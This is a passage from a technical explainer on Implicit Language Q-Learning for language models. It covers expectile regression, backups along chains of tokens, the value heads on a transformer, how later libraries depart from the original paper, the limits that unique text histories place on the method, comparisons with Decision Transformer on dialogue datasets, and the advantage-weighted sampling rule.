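| 5 | 0.031 | 0.168 | 0.590 | 0.951 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 1 |
| 20 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 1 |
| 50 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 1 |

The column for τ = 0.5 gives the value of the recorded behaviour, which SARSA would learn. A higher τ helps a lot, but any fixed τ below 1 falls further short as the task gets longer. Each fork acts like an extra discount of τ, and at τ = 0.9 one fork lowers the value about as much as ten steps of ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99. To keep the start at 0.9 or above, τ has to be at least 0.979 for five forks and 0.998 for fifty. The shortfall is larger when the right token is rarer. If the recorded speakers choose it only one time in ten, τ = 0.9 values the start of five forks at 0.031, the same value SARSA gives when they choose it half the time.

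Even when the value at the start is low, a model that picks the highest Q would get through the whole chain, because the right token has a higher Q than the wrong one at every fork, even at τ = 0.5. A low value can cause a wrong choice when the model has an alternative to the chain. Suppose that, before the first fork, it can instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.3. At τ = 0.7 it takes the 0.3, because its value for the five forks is only 0.168. At τ = 0.9 it correctly enters the chain, but if there were twelve or more forks, it would take the 0.3 instead. Errors in the network's estimates can also easily hide small differences in Q. At the first of five forks, the right token's Q is 0.66 higher than the wrong one's at τ = 0.9, but only 0.06 higher at τ = 0.5.

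The same chain shows how backups stitch recordings together. Suppose some recordings start at the first fork and stop after the third, while others start at the fourth and include the reward, so no recording covers the whole route. A policy that imitated only the highest-scoring recordings would use just the second group and learn nothing about the first three forks. Backups first raise V at the fourth fork, using the recordings that reach the reward. The first group leads up to that fork, so the last right token in those recordings gains value next, then the one before it. Stitching requires only that the recordings pass through a common state. In a maze, the state can be a position, which many routes share.

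### The original experiments in mazes

Kostrikov and colleagues first illustrated the effect of many backups in a small U-shaped maze with one start and one goal, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 10. The dataset contained one optimal route and 99 routes of random moves. A quarter of all moves sent the agent to a random position. The single-step method learned values that faded much too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was poor. IQL with τ = 0.95 came close to the true optimal values.

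The larger test used six tasks from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning, in which a four-legged robot moves through a maze. On these ant mazes, IQL scored 378.0 in total, compared with 303.6 for conservative Q-learning and 125.3 for the single-step method. The totals for each maze size, which cover two tasks each, show where the methods differ.

| Method | Small mazes | Medium mazes | Large mazes |
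|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 149.7 | 141.2 | 87.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 158.0 | 114.9 | 30.7 |
| Single-step method | 125.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The single-step method was competitive in the small mazes but failed almost completely in the larger ones, much as the chain of forks would suggest. On the nine running and hopping tasks, the total scores of conservative Q-learning and the single-step method were both within eight points of IQL's.

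In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) reimplemented all three methods in a common framework. IQL scored 384.0 on the ant mazes and the single-step method scored 115.2, so this difference is reliable. Conservative Q-learning reached only 89.0, even after a careful search for better settings. How well it performs in these mazes is therefore uncertain, though it does not beat IQL on either figure.

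It is also unclear whether the ant mazes demonstrate stitching. Kostrikov and colleagues say that the medium and large mazes require it, but Park and colleagues list the D4RL ant mazes among the tasks that do not test it. Park and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the robot must join the start of one recording to the end of another to reach a new goal. For their own benchmark, they cut the recordings down to at most four maze cells, so a robot may have to combine up to eight recordings. On these recordings GCIQL, the version of IQL that takes the goal as an additional input, succeeded 29 per cent of the time in the medium maze, 7 per cent in the large one and 0 per cent in the giant one. With longer recordings, its success rates were 71, 34 and 0 per cent.

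This decline with length fits the fork example, but poor values are only part of the cause. HIQL learns the same kind of value function as GCIVL but uses it differently, first picking a nearby subgoal and then an action that leads there. On the short recordings, HIQL reached 94 per cent in the medium maze and 67 per cent in the large one, while GCIVL reached 44 and 18 per cent. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, give a likely reason for the difference. With a discount, the benefit of any single action shrinks exponentially with the distance to the goal, so a distant goal gives little guidance about the next move. A nearby subgoal makes the differences between actions larger. Even HIQL reached only 2 per cent in the giant maze.

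### Why not set τ close to 1?

Kostrikov and colleagues found that a larger τ improved scores in the ant mazes, as expected from the fork example. A larger τ can lower scores on the running and hopping tasks, where Kang and colleagues found that raising it reduced IQL's total by 16.2 per cent. Other details mattered about as much; for example, leaving out reward rescaling reduced the total by 17.2 per cent.

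One cause is that a high expectile, like a maximum, turns random errors in Q into a consistent overestimate. Suppose all the tokens recorded after some history are worth the same, and their Q estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. V then exceeds the true value by 0.034 at τ = 0.7, by 0.086 at τ = 0.9 and by 0.17 at τ = 0.99. If similar errors occur at each of twenty successive histories, V at the first of them is about 1.6 too high at τ = 0.9, even with a discount of 0.99. Omura and colleagues compared learned values with the returns their robots obtained and found that the overestimate grew with τ. In a toy problem, they also found that noise inflates the maximum less when the actions differ widely in true value, because it then seldom changes which action looks best.

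The upper bound in the convergence theorem assumes exact Q values, so it does not guard against errors in learned Q values. In practice, a low τ undervalues long chains of good choices and a high τ amplifies noise, so the best setting depends on the length of the task and the accuracy of Q.

A high τ also makes V slow to come down when it is too high. Suppose that V at some history is above Q for every recorded token, perhaps because Q was overestimated early in training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and τ = 0.99, each update removes only 0.2 per cent of the error, so halving it takes about 350 updates. Halving an underestimate of the same size takes about three. At τ = 0.9, halving the overestimate takes about 34 updates. Since Q keeps changing during training, V at a very high τ can still reflect earlier overestimates long after Q has come down, and it passes them back to earlier histories.

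Ghanem and Ghogho found that a high τ could help or hurt their single-function method. On a task with three cubes, an expectile above the mean raised the success rate from 0 to 64.5 per cent. In a giant ant maze, τ = 0.99 was brittle, and for some settings the mean remained competitive. Under strong random disturbances, they got the best result in a cube task by combining a high τ with several Q networks and lowering the target where the networks disagreed. With τ = 0.95 this gave 89.3 per cent, against 59.0 per cent for τ = 0.8 without the correction.

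Omura and colleagues instead lowered τ steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 during training, so that early backups spread good values quickly and later ones removed the bias. This schedule averaged a score of 746.1 across ten movement tasks, compared with 657.9 for ordinary soft actor-critic. A schedule that kept τ high for longer scored 694.9. But their robots continued to gather experience, so the benefit may not carry over to a fixed set of dialogues.

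## How are the Q and V heads attached to a transformer and trained?

A state in the maze tasks is a short list of numbers, such as the robot's position and joint angles, but in text it is a history of up to 1,024 tokens. Snell and colleagues therefore compute Q and V with a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer produces a vector at each position in a text that summarises the text up to that point, and a small network on top, called a head, turns that vector into an output. An ordinary language model has one head, which gives a score (logit) to every possible next token, and ILQL adds heads for Q and V.

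### Three transformers

The original system contains three versions of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The behaviour model π_β keeps the ordinary head and learns to imitate the recorded speaker. The value network has two Q heads and one V head instead. The target network is a slowly changing copy of the value network and supplies the Q̂ values for fitting V. GPT-2 small has vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives roughly these sizes:

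| Network | Output at each position | How its weights change | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | One logit per token | Imitation of the recorded speaker | 124 million |
| Value network | Two Q values per token and one V | Gradient descent on the ILQL loss | 282 million |
| Target network | Two Q values per token | A 0.5 per cent move towards the value network at each update | 281 million |

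A Q head has one output for each token in the vocabulary because every token is a possible action. V depends only on the history, so its head outputs a single number. Each head has two layers. The first expands the transformer's output vector from 768 to 1,536 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero, and the second computes the head's outputs. With 50,257 outputs, one Q head has about 78 million parameters, so the two Q heads together are larger than the GPT-2 model beneath them. The V head has about 1.2 million parameters.

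The two Q heads start from different random weights and are trained on the same targets. As in IQL, Q̂ is the lower of the two estimates from the target network. If their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lower estimate averages 0.056 below the true value, which offsets part of the overestimation that a high expectile causes. But both heads take the same vector as input, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, the correction shrinks to 0.018.

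At each update, Polyak averaging sets every weight in the target network to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the corresponding weight in the value network. The target network takes 138 updates to move halfway to a new value. Without this delay, a mistaken rise in Q would immediately raise V, which would raise the targets for Q at earlier tokens, and the error could grow quickly.

### One loss for a whole dialogue

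IQL for robots trains on single recorded steps. Snell and colleagues sample whole sequences, so that each value depends on the full history, and because Q and V share a transformer they add the two losses together:

L = Σᵢ [ ( rᵢ + γ · V(hᵢ₊₁) − Q(hᵢ, aᵢ) )² + L_τ( Q̂(hᵢ, aᵢ) − V(hᵢ) ) ]

The loss is summed over the model's own tokens in each dialogue, and training minimises the average of this sum over the dataset. Each Q head has its own squared error. The full loss also includes a cross-entropy term that lowers Q for tokens absent from the data.

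V(hᵢ₊₁) comes from the same network as Q(hᵢ, aᵢ), so gradient descent could also reduce the squared error by moving V(hᵢ₊₁) towards Q. That would pass information in the wrong direction, from earlier tokens to later ones. Implementations therefore treat the target as a fixed number. The open-source library trlX, which has its own version of ILQL, explicitly blocks the gradient through V(hᵢ₊₁).

In a causal transformer, no position can use later ones, so the vector at each position is the same as if the text ended there. One pass over a dialogue therefore produces the vectors for all its histories, and the heads convert these into Q and V. V(hᵢ₊₁) needs no extra computation because it is the V output for the next history in the same dialogue. One pass through the value network and one through the target network supply every term in the sum.

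Without the causal mask, the estimated value of a question could depend on its recorded answer, which doesn't exist yet when the model generates the question. Preventing this without the mask would take a separate pass for each history, or 500 passes for a dialogue with 500 actions.

### Nine actions in a short dialogue

Suppose the questioner asks "Is it outdoors?" and the answerer says "Yes". The questioner then asks "What animal?", and the answer, "Zebra", identifies the picture. If each word and question mark is one token, and each question ends with an end-of-turn token, the questioner takes nine actions. The table shows the target for Q for each action, using invented values for V.

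| Recorded token | Reward | V of the next history | Target for Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is | 0 | −2.9 | −2.87 |
| it | 0 | −3.0 | −2.97 |
| outdoors | 0 | −3.2 | −3.17 |
| ? | 0 | −3.3 | −3.27 |
| end of turn | −3 | −0.6 | −3.59 |
| What | 0 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| animal | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| ? | 0 | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| end of turn | 0 | none | 0 |

The first question loses one point because the picture is still unidentified and two more because the answer is "Yes". The whole penalty is assigned to the questioner's end-of-turn token, the last action before the reply. The original code, in Sea-Snell's repository *Implicit Language Q Learning*, represents a dialogue as a list of utterances and pairs only the model's own utterances with rewards. The code can also reward individual tokens, but Snell and colleagues set that reward to zero in all their experiments.

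The answerer's words add no terms to the loss, because the model doesn't choose them, but they matter as part of the history. When the questioner chooses its next token after its first end-of-turn token, the history already includes "Yes". The transformer's vector at the end of that reply provides both the −0.6 in the table and the Q value for "What". A forty-word reply would still count as one step of discounting.

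Skipping the reply requires a record of which positions belong to the model. trlX stores these positions in lists for each dialogue, which its training code builds by alternating between the other speaker's phrases and the model's. Snell and colleagues make the same division when they train the original behaviour model to predict only the questioner's tokens.

One pass computes all nine updates, but each backup moves the penalty only one token further back, and the penalty must go through the slow copy four times to reach "Is". If every history had a separate estimate, the copy would delay the penalty by about 200 updates each time on average, or 800 in total, on top of the time V takes to adjust. A reward would take about 20,000 updates to travel back 100 tokens. In a neural network, the estimates for similar histories move together, so the real delay may be much shorter.

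### A discount on every token

Because each token is an action, the discount factor γ = 0.99 applies once per token. A reward 69 tokens away has a weight of about 0.5, one 100 tokens away about 0.37, and one 500 tokens away less than 0.01. Dialogues in the Visual Dialogue dataset have ten rounds. If each question takes seven tokens, including the end-of-turn token, the result of the tenth round still has a weight of about 0.5 at the first token. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens before the reward, γ would have to be 0.999 to keep the weight at about 0.37.

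Because discounting is applied per token, a question's length also slightly affects its value. In the example, the penalty of −3 counts as −2.88 at the first word. With ten more tokens in the question, it would count as −2.61. No reward in Visual Dialogue is above zero, so the discount slightly favours longer questions, whereas positive rewards would favour shorter ones. The difference of 0.27 is small compared with the two points a question can avoid losing by not drawing a "yes" or "no" answer, but it could decide between two otherwise equal questions.

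### What training leaves out, and what it costs

Every quantity in the loss comes from a recorded dialogue or from the value and target networks, so training never generates text. Some other methods, such as CHAI, need generated text. CHAI is an earlier dialogue method that treats a whole utterance as the action and compares each recorded utterance with alternatives from a language model. When Snell and colleagues tested it, they generated five alternatives per utterance in advance, which took more than 30 hours on one GPU for Visual Dialogue.

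ILQL learns values without querying a separate language model, and uses the behaviour model's probabilities only when generating text. The method of Jaques and colleagues, by contrast, adds a pretrained model's log-probability for each recorded token to the target for Q. Errors in those probabilities then become errors in the values, and the language model has to run throughout training. Sea-Snell's suggested workflow for ILQL trains the behaviour model first and loads it when value training begins, but changing one setting trains both at the same time.

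ILQL needs more computation than imitation alone. It uses three transformers in training and two when generating text, because each new token needs a pass through both the behaviour model and the value network. By the parameter counts above, that is about 690 million parameters in training and 410 million in generation, compared with 124 million for imitation alone. Snell and colleagues report that training took about twice as long as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and they left reducing the extra computation to future work. Training was still practical at the scale of GPT-2 small, where no run took more than 72 hours on a single V100 GPU.

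### How later software departs from the paper

trlX cuts the cost by putting the language-model head, the Q heads and the V head on one shared transformer. This saves memory, but the value losses now also change the vectors that the language model uses to predict words. In the original design, a badly trained value network could not damage the behaviour model itself.

In trlX, only the Q heads have a target copy, so any change to the shared transformer alters Q̂ immediately. The user chooses how often the copy updates and how far it moves toward the current weights each time. With the default in the model code, the copy stays fixed between updates and then moves 99 per cent of the way, whereas the original moves its copy 0.5 per cent at every update.

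The total loss in trlX is

L = L_Q + L_V + c₁ · L_likelihood + c₂ · L_LM

The user sets the weights c₁ and c₂. In an earlier version of trlX, L_LM was ordinary cross-entropy on all tokens, including the other speaker's. The later version covers only the model's own tokens and multiplies each token's loss by exp(b · (Q̂ − V)), where b is another setting. If training fits this loss exactly, the language-model head no longer imitates the data but favours high-advantage tokens, as if b times the advantage had been added to the behaviour model's log-probabilities. When trlX generates text, it adds a further β times the advantage, so the effective multiplier is b + β. Setting b to zero restores plain imitation.

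trlX also handles rewards differently. It accepts one score per dialogue, subtracts the dataset's average, divides by the standard deviation and places the result on the model's last token. The example dialogue scores −3 in total. If the average were −11 and the standard deviation 5, its final end-of-turn token would receive a reward of +1.6, and the token after "outdoors?" would receive nothing, although that question caused the whole penalty. The model could learn the question's effect only from differences between this dialogue and others. The original format gives that information directly, so trlX discards useful detail whenever a dataset has a separate reward for each turn.

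AgileRL, another library, keeps most of the original settings. Its documentation page, *Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL)*, lists a target rate of 0.005, a discount of 0.99 and two Q heads as defaults. The default expectile level is 0.6, which Snell and colleagues used only for Reddit comments. On their other tasks they tried 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. AgileRL can also treat whole utterances as actions, replace the target network's weights all at once, and keep Q values within a chosen range. An upper limit of zero would help in Visual Dialogue, where no history can be worth more than that.

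The paper and both libraries use alpha and beta for different settings. In the paper, α is the weight of the likelihood term and β multiplies the advantage during generation. In both libraries, alpha is the update rate of the target copy, and beta, in the training settings, controls how strongly the advantage weights the language-model loss. Setting the libraries' alpha to 1.0, the paper's α for Visual Dialogue, would remove the target copy's delay.

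BOOST, the most recent of these variants, differs most from the original. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*. It learns how much weight to give each training dialogue and uses ILQL as one of two possible losses. Its Q and V heads are single linear layers on the final vector of one shared transformer. A linear head can still represent complicated values if training also adapts the transformer beneath it, but the same vector then has to serve several heads with no further processing. Neither group varied the depth of the heads in its ablations, so how depth affects results is unknown.

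Linear heads save memory. For GPT-2 small, a linear Q head has about 39 million parameters, half as many as in the original design. Verma and colleagues also train the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B. Its vectors are longer and its vocabulary is larger, so two linear Q heads have about 1.05 billion parameters, compared with about 2.2 billion for two-layer heads in the original proportions. Two linear heads add about 13 per cent to the parameters of Llama-3-8B and 62 per cent to those of GPT-2 small, though Verma and colleagues call the addition negligible.

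The loss that Verma and colleagues write fits V to the current Q values, without a slowly updated copy of Q. BOOST keeps a second set of heads, but uses it to learn how much weight to give each dialogue. Verma and colleagues formally define an action as a whole utterance and set γ to 1, although a Q head with one output per vocabulary token only makes sense if the actions are tokens.

The rule for generating text in the BOOST experiments also leaves out the behaviour model and chooses tokens in proportion to exp(β · (Q − V)) alone. Without that model, the likelihood term has to keep the text close to the data. It is given a weight of 10, whereas Snell and colleagues used weights from 0.0001 to 1 for ILQL. In early experiments, Snell and colleagues found that generating text from the values alone required careful tuning of this weight. The ILQL scores in the BOOST experiments are therefore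 weak evidence of how the original three-network system would have done on the same tasks.

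## What is the maximum taken over when almost every text prefix is unique?

In the three-token example, V could approach the value of the best token because the dataset contained several tokens after the same history. But a history in ILQL is the complete text so far, and after the first few words most texts have no exact match elsewhere in the dataset. Each of these histories has only one next token in the dataset, so the in-dataset maximum is taken over that token alone.

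### How soon text stops repeating

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) compared recent human writing with an older corpus of 334 billion tokens. Only 5 per cent of the two-token sequences in the new text were missing from the corpus, but 98 per cent of the ten-token sequences were. On average, the longest run of tokens preceding a given position that also occurred somewhere in the corpus was 4.74 tokens. Smaller corpora lack more of the short sequences. In Wikitext-103, 31 per cent of the three-word sequences in the test text never occur in the training text, according to *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021).

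These measurements come from other corpora, so they show only roughly how soon a dialogue becomes unique. They count a match anywhere in the corpus, while two histories have to agree from their first token, which makes matches rarer. But conversations often open with the same greeting, which makes matches more common. On Reddit, the history begins with the comment the model is answering, so two replies share a history only if they answer the same comment.

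### What exact fitting gives

Suppose that the value network fits every recorded history separately, as if it were filling in a table. If a history occurs once, the expectile loss for V there has a single Q value to fit, and V equals that Q at every τ. Any longer history that starts with a unique one is also unique, so the same holds at every later step. Substituting V = Q into the target for Q gives

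Q(hᵢ, aᵢ) = rᵢ + γ · Q(hᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) = rᵢ + γ · rᵢ₊₁ + γ² · rᵢ₊₂ + …

which is the discounted return of that one recording. In the dialogue that began "Is it outdoors?", the Q value of "Is" is the discounted penalty, −2.88, whether τ is 0.5 or 0.999. On unique histories, then, ILQL learns the same values as the single-step method, and both could skip the backups and fit the observed returns directly.

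At a prefix that appears only once in the data, Q and V are equal, so the recorded token's advantage is zero whether the dialogue went well or badly. The backups provide no target for any other token. A table of values would therefore not help choose a token.

The expectile can still have an effect where recorded dialogues share a history and then diverge, but there are few such histories. If 10,000 different dialogues all start from an empty history, they can diverge at no more than 9,999 distinct histories, regardless of the dialogues' length. At 70 questioner tokens each, these dialogues contain 700,000 actions. Some of the divergences come from the other speaker's replies, where the questioner has no choice to make.

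### A coin flip at a branch

Suppose that many different tokens follow one history in the data, that each occurs once, and that every conversation then goes its own way. Suppose also that the final score is 1 or 0 with equal chance, whichever token came first. The history is worth 0.5. But exact fitting sets each token's Q to the outcome of its one conversation, so half of the Q values are 1 and half are 0. At τ = 0.9 the balance condition is

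0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × 0.5 × V

and V is 0.9. The model would then give up a guaranteed 0.7 earlier in the conversation to reach a history worth 0.5.

IQL fits Q with a squared error to average out such luck, but here each average contains only one outcome, so the luck is still in the Q values when the expectile is taken. If every token occurred more often, the error would shrink:

| Times each token occurs | V at τ = 0.9 (true value 0.5) |
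|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.54 |

The bias arises only at branches, where a history has more than one recorded next token. With only one, V is 0 or 1, which is very noisy but correct on average. With two, V averages 0.7, and if two such histories follow from an earlier one, V at the earlier one averages 0.85. So under exact fitting, the expectile has no effect where histories are unique, and at branches it may respond to luck as strongly as to good choices.

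### What generalisation adds, and what it risks

Training a transformer on one history also shifts its value estimates for similar histories, unlike a table that stores each value separately. Kostrikov and colleagues state that their method uses the network's capacity to generalise to estimate the value of the best available action. Robotics also requires this generalisation because joint angles rarely repeat exactly. But nearly equal angles usually mean nearly the same situation, while adding "not" to a text can reverse its meaning.

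Generalisation helps if nothing in the coin-flip conversations predicts the outcome, because a network that doesn't memorise them gives every token a Q of about 0.5, and V is then about 0.5 too. It also helps if the network treats many differently worded histories as alike. V then becomes an expectile over all the tokens that followed any of them, so there are again alternatives to compare. During generation, the model soon writes a history that no recording contains, so generalisation is the only source of values.

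The network may merge histories that differ in something important. Suppose any reply satisfies half of all customers and no reply satisfies the other half. If Q distinguishes the two groups but V does not, V at τ = 0.9 is 0.9 for both, because the expectile reflects the easy customers instead of the good replies. If Q merges them as well, Q and V are both 0.5, and the model can't learn which earlier questions lead to which kind of conversation.

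*Offline RL with Observation Histories* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2023) analyses a method that estimates values from counts and subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded choices. The paper proves a bound on how far this method falls short of the best policy. The bound grows with the number of possible histories, which grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a summary of the history is enough to predict its value, the bound depends on the number of summaries instead, plus an extra term for errors in the summary. This is a worst-case bound for a different algorithm, so it does not show that ILQL fails on text.

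In the word game Wordle, summarizing the history can greatly reduce the number of distinct states. The player has six guesses at a five-letter word, and each guess returns one of three colours for every letter, so five guesses can produce up to 243⁵, or about 850 billion, sequences of feedback. To choose the next guess, the player only needs to know which words are still possible and how many guesses remain.

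Hong and colleagues tested whether a network learns such summaries on its own. They added a bisimulation loss, which places two histories close together if they lead to similar rewards and similar next observations. On Wordle games played by people, ILQL scored −2.21 without the loss and −2.19 with it, a difference within the margin of error. Plain imitation scored −2.83. Ordinary ILQL training also lowered the bisimulation loss without optimizing for it, which suggests that the transformer was already learning a useful summary. The added loss helped more in a 3D maze observed only through a camera, where it raised conservative Q-learning from 0.43 to 0.58 on the harder version, so networks do not always learn useful summaries on their own. Open conversation may be closer to the maze than to Wordle, which has a tiny vocabulary and exact rules.

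### Single replies and shared situations

When a model writes one reply, it adds each token to the end of the text, so two different beginnings never lead to the same later history. The possible replies therefore form a tree. Stitching needs recordings with different beginnings to reach a common state, so it is impossible when each state is an exact history.

Two multi-turn dialogues can reach equivalent situations by different routes. One questioner may learn that the photograph shows a zebra and then that it was taken outdoors, while another may learn the same facts in reverse order. The same next question is good in both cases. The histories still form a tree, because each one contains the whole dialogue so far, and the recorded dialogues overlap only for a network that represents the two situations similarly.

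Some systems that train language models as agents avoid the problem by comparing actions taken in the same state of the environment. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt the same task many times, then compared the actions it took whenever different attempts reached the same state, such as the same page of search results in a simulated shop. This improved results by more than 9 per cent in the shop and more than 12 per cent on household tasks, relative to a method that gives every step in an attempt the same credit.

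Even there, many steps have no exact match. On the household tasks, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) found that 30 to 36 per cent of steps had no match in any attempt. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an unmatched step contributes nothing to this scheme's comparison of individual actions. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that steps matched only on their current state can have different pasts, which may bias the comparison. Recorded conversations between different people probably overlap less than these agents' attempts, which all repeat one task from one starting point.

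### Does a tree leave anything for Q-learning to gain?

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, learns from rewards by imitation. It trains a model to predict each token from the history and the return that the recording eventually achieved, and at generation time it asks for a high return. With unlimited data, the probability of token a when the model asks for return g is

π(a | h, g) = π_β(a | h) · P(g | h, a) / P(g | h)

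where P(g | h, a) is the share of recordings with return g among those that continue h with a. In the film-review example, only sentences that begin "The movie wasn't" ever score +1. A model that asks for +1 therefore writes "wasn't" and continues with the superb review. ILQL at τ = 0.9 would still write "was".

In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) prove that return-conditioned imitation finds the best policy if outcomes are deterministic, the data contain the best return from every starting point, and the model is conditioned on exactly that return. This method cannot in general stitch together parts of different trajectories, but that doesn't matter on a tree, where only one path leads to each state.

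The result fails when outcomes depend on chance. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with concrete numbers, a good action succeeds nine times in ten but makes up only a tenth of the data, while a bad action succeeds one time in ten and makes up the rest. Successes from each action make up 9 per cent of the data, so a model conditioned on success picks either with equal probability and succeeds half the time. Q-learning can learn that the actions are worth 0.9 and 0.1 if each appears often enough in the data or the network generalises across similar cases. It loses this advantage if every continuation is unique and the network memorises its outcome.

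In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply the tree argument to dialogue. They hypothesise that stitching is impossible when generating a reply, and that Decision Transformer and ILQL should therefore perform comparably.

### The experiment on customer dialogues

Sodhi and colleagues used three collections of conversations in which an agent helps a customer. ABCD has over 10,000 conversations about online shopping, MultiWoz 2.2 has over 10,000 about hotels, trains and similar bookings, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about cinema tickets. The model writes the agent's next reply. The reward is 1 if the reply is close enough in meaning to what the human agent wrote, and 0 otherwise, based on a threshold of 0.6 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity between sentences.

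They first trained a base model, mostly DistilGPT2 with 82 million parameters, to imitate the human agents. For every context they then collected the human reply and five replies from the base model, scored all six, and trained the other methods on the result. ILQL ranked replies better than it wrote them, so they report it only as a ranker that picks the best of several base model replies. The table gives average rewards. The writing scores come from models trained on 80 per cent of the scored replies.

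| Method | ABCD, writing | MultiWoz, writing | TaskMaster-3, writing | ABCD, ranking | TaskMaster-3, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.276 | 0.130 | 0.446 | 0.251 | 0.388 |
| Imitation of all six replies | 0.285 | 0.163 | 0.450 | 0.244 | 0.377 |
| Imitation of successful replies | 0.307 | 0.179 | 0.453 | 0.266 | 0.426 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.321 | 0.171 | 0.460 | 0.257 | 0.442 |
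| ILQL | – | – | – | 0.285 | 0.439 |

Learning from the reward helped on every dataset, though only slightly on TaskMaster-3. People who compared 100 ABCD replies with the human originals also favoured the methods that learn from the reward. They rated similarity at 1.98 out of 3 for the base model, 2.27 for imitation of successful replies and 2.36 for Decision Transformer. With a reward of 0 or 1 and unlimited data, the last two methods learn the same distribution of successful replies, so their results should be close. With only 20 per cent of the data, Decision Transformer did better on all three datasets, perhaps because it also learns from the failures.

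The researchers separately compared Decision Transformer with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that generates new replies during training and learns from their rewards. PPO scored 0.274 on ABCD, 0.147 on MultiWoz and 0.452 on TaskMaster-3, while Decision Transformer scored 0.314, 0.176 and 0.465. PPO was no better than the base model on ABCD. The researchers did not compare PPO with ILQL, so this result is not evidence for or against the tree hypothesis.

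The evidence for the hypothesis comes from the two ranking columns, and it is mixed. On TaskMaster-3, ILQL and Decision Transformer are 0.003 apart, as predicted. On ABCD, ILQL leads Decision Transformer by 0.028, which is more than Decision Transformer's lead over the base model. The table of ranking scores has no error bars, and there is no ILQL score for MultiWoz.

Ranking is also a weak test of Q-learning. The replies being ranked are complete, and the reward arrives at the end of each reply, so a network that only predicted this reward could rank them without Bellman backups or expectile regression. ILQL's lead on ABCD may show that a value network ranks finished replies better than a model trained to write them, which would be compatible with the tree hypothesis.

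The data favour return-conditioned imitation in one respect, because that method needs the best return to appear in the data, and every context includes the human reply, which always earns 1. The histories are also not entirely unique. Six replies follow each context, so the expectile can act where they diverge. The only expectile level listed is 0.7, so the results do not show whether the expectile made any difference.

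Complete histories form a tree by definition, and we can prove that the two methods agree on a deterministic tree with full coverage. We need experiments to learn whether a trained network still finds shared situations in real dialogue, and a single-reply experiment with no multi-turn counterpart can't settle that. Sodhi and colleagues leave rewards over several turns to future work.

In Visual Dialogue with the yes/no penalty, Snell and colleagues measured −5.57 for ILQL and −6.70 for Decision Transformer. The tree argument alone would imply no gain here, since these histories also form a tree. Situations shared between histories could explain the difference, but so could the answerer's unpredictable replies, which return-conditioned imitation handles badly.

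The Reddit experiment is harder to reconcile with exact fitting, because each episode is a single reply. Trained on real upvotes, ILQL at τ = 0.6 scored 9.83 out of 10, and the single-step method, which is the same system at τ = 0.5, scored 6.23. Where histories are unique, exact fitting gives both methods the same values. Generalisation or shared openings must have mattered, unless the gap comes from differences between training runs. Such a small change in τ seems unlikely to explain so large a gap by itself.

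## How do the learned values change which token is sampled?

At each step, ILQL adjusts the behaviour model's probability for every possible next token using the learned values, then samples from the adjusted probabilities. It has no separate network for choosing tokens.

### The rule

Snell and colleagues score each token by adding β times its advantage to its log-probability under the behaviour model:

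score(a) = log π_β(a | h) + β · (Q(h, a) − V(h))

They then exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum, so that the results are probabilities again:

π(a | h) = π_β(a | h) · exp(β(Q(h, a) − V(h))) / Z(h)

Z(h) is the sum of the numerator over the whole vocabulary. At β = 0, the model imitates the data. For larger β, each extra point of Q multiplies a token's odds by exp(β), which is 1.65 at β = 0.5 and 2.72 at β = 1.

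In the running example, three tokens have Q values of 0, 4 and 10 and frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and V is 5.89 at τ = 0.9. With β = 0.5, the scores are −3.64, −1.86 and −0.25. Their exponentials are 0.026, 0.156 and 0.781, which sum to 0.963. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.16 and 0.81, so the token with the highest Q value is now sampled about 81% of the time instead of 10%.

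| β | Token with Q = 0 | Token with Q = 4 | Token with Q = 10 | Average Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 2.60 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 39% | 43% | 5.89 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 16% | 81% | 8.76 |
| 1 | 0.02% | 1% | 99% | 9.94 |

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten changes the sampler in the same way as multiplying β by ten. trlX divides dialogue scores by their standard deviation and sets β to 1 by default when generating, so an advantage of one standard deviation of the scores multiplies a token's odds by 2.72.

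### Where the rule comes from

Many other rules would also favour tokens with high Q. The exponential one is the best possible trade between high Q and closeness to the behaviour model, if we measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π_β(a) )

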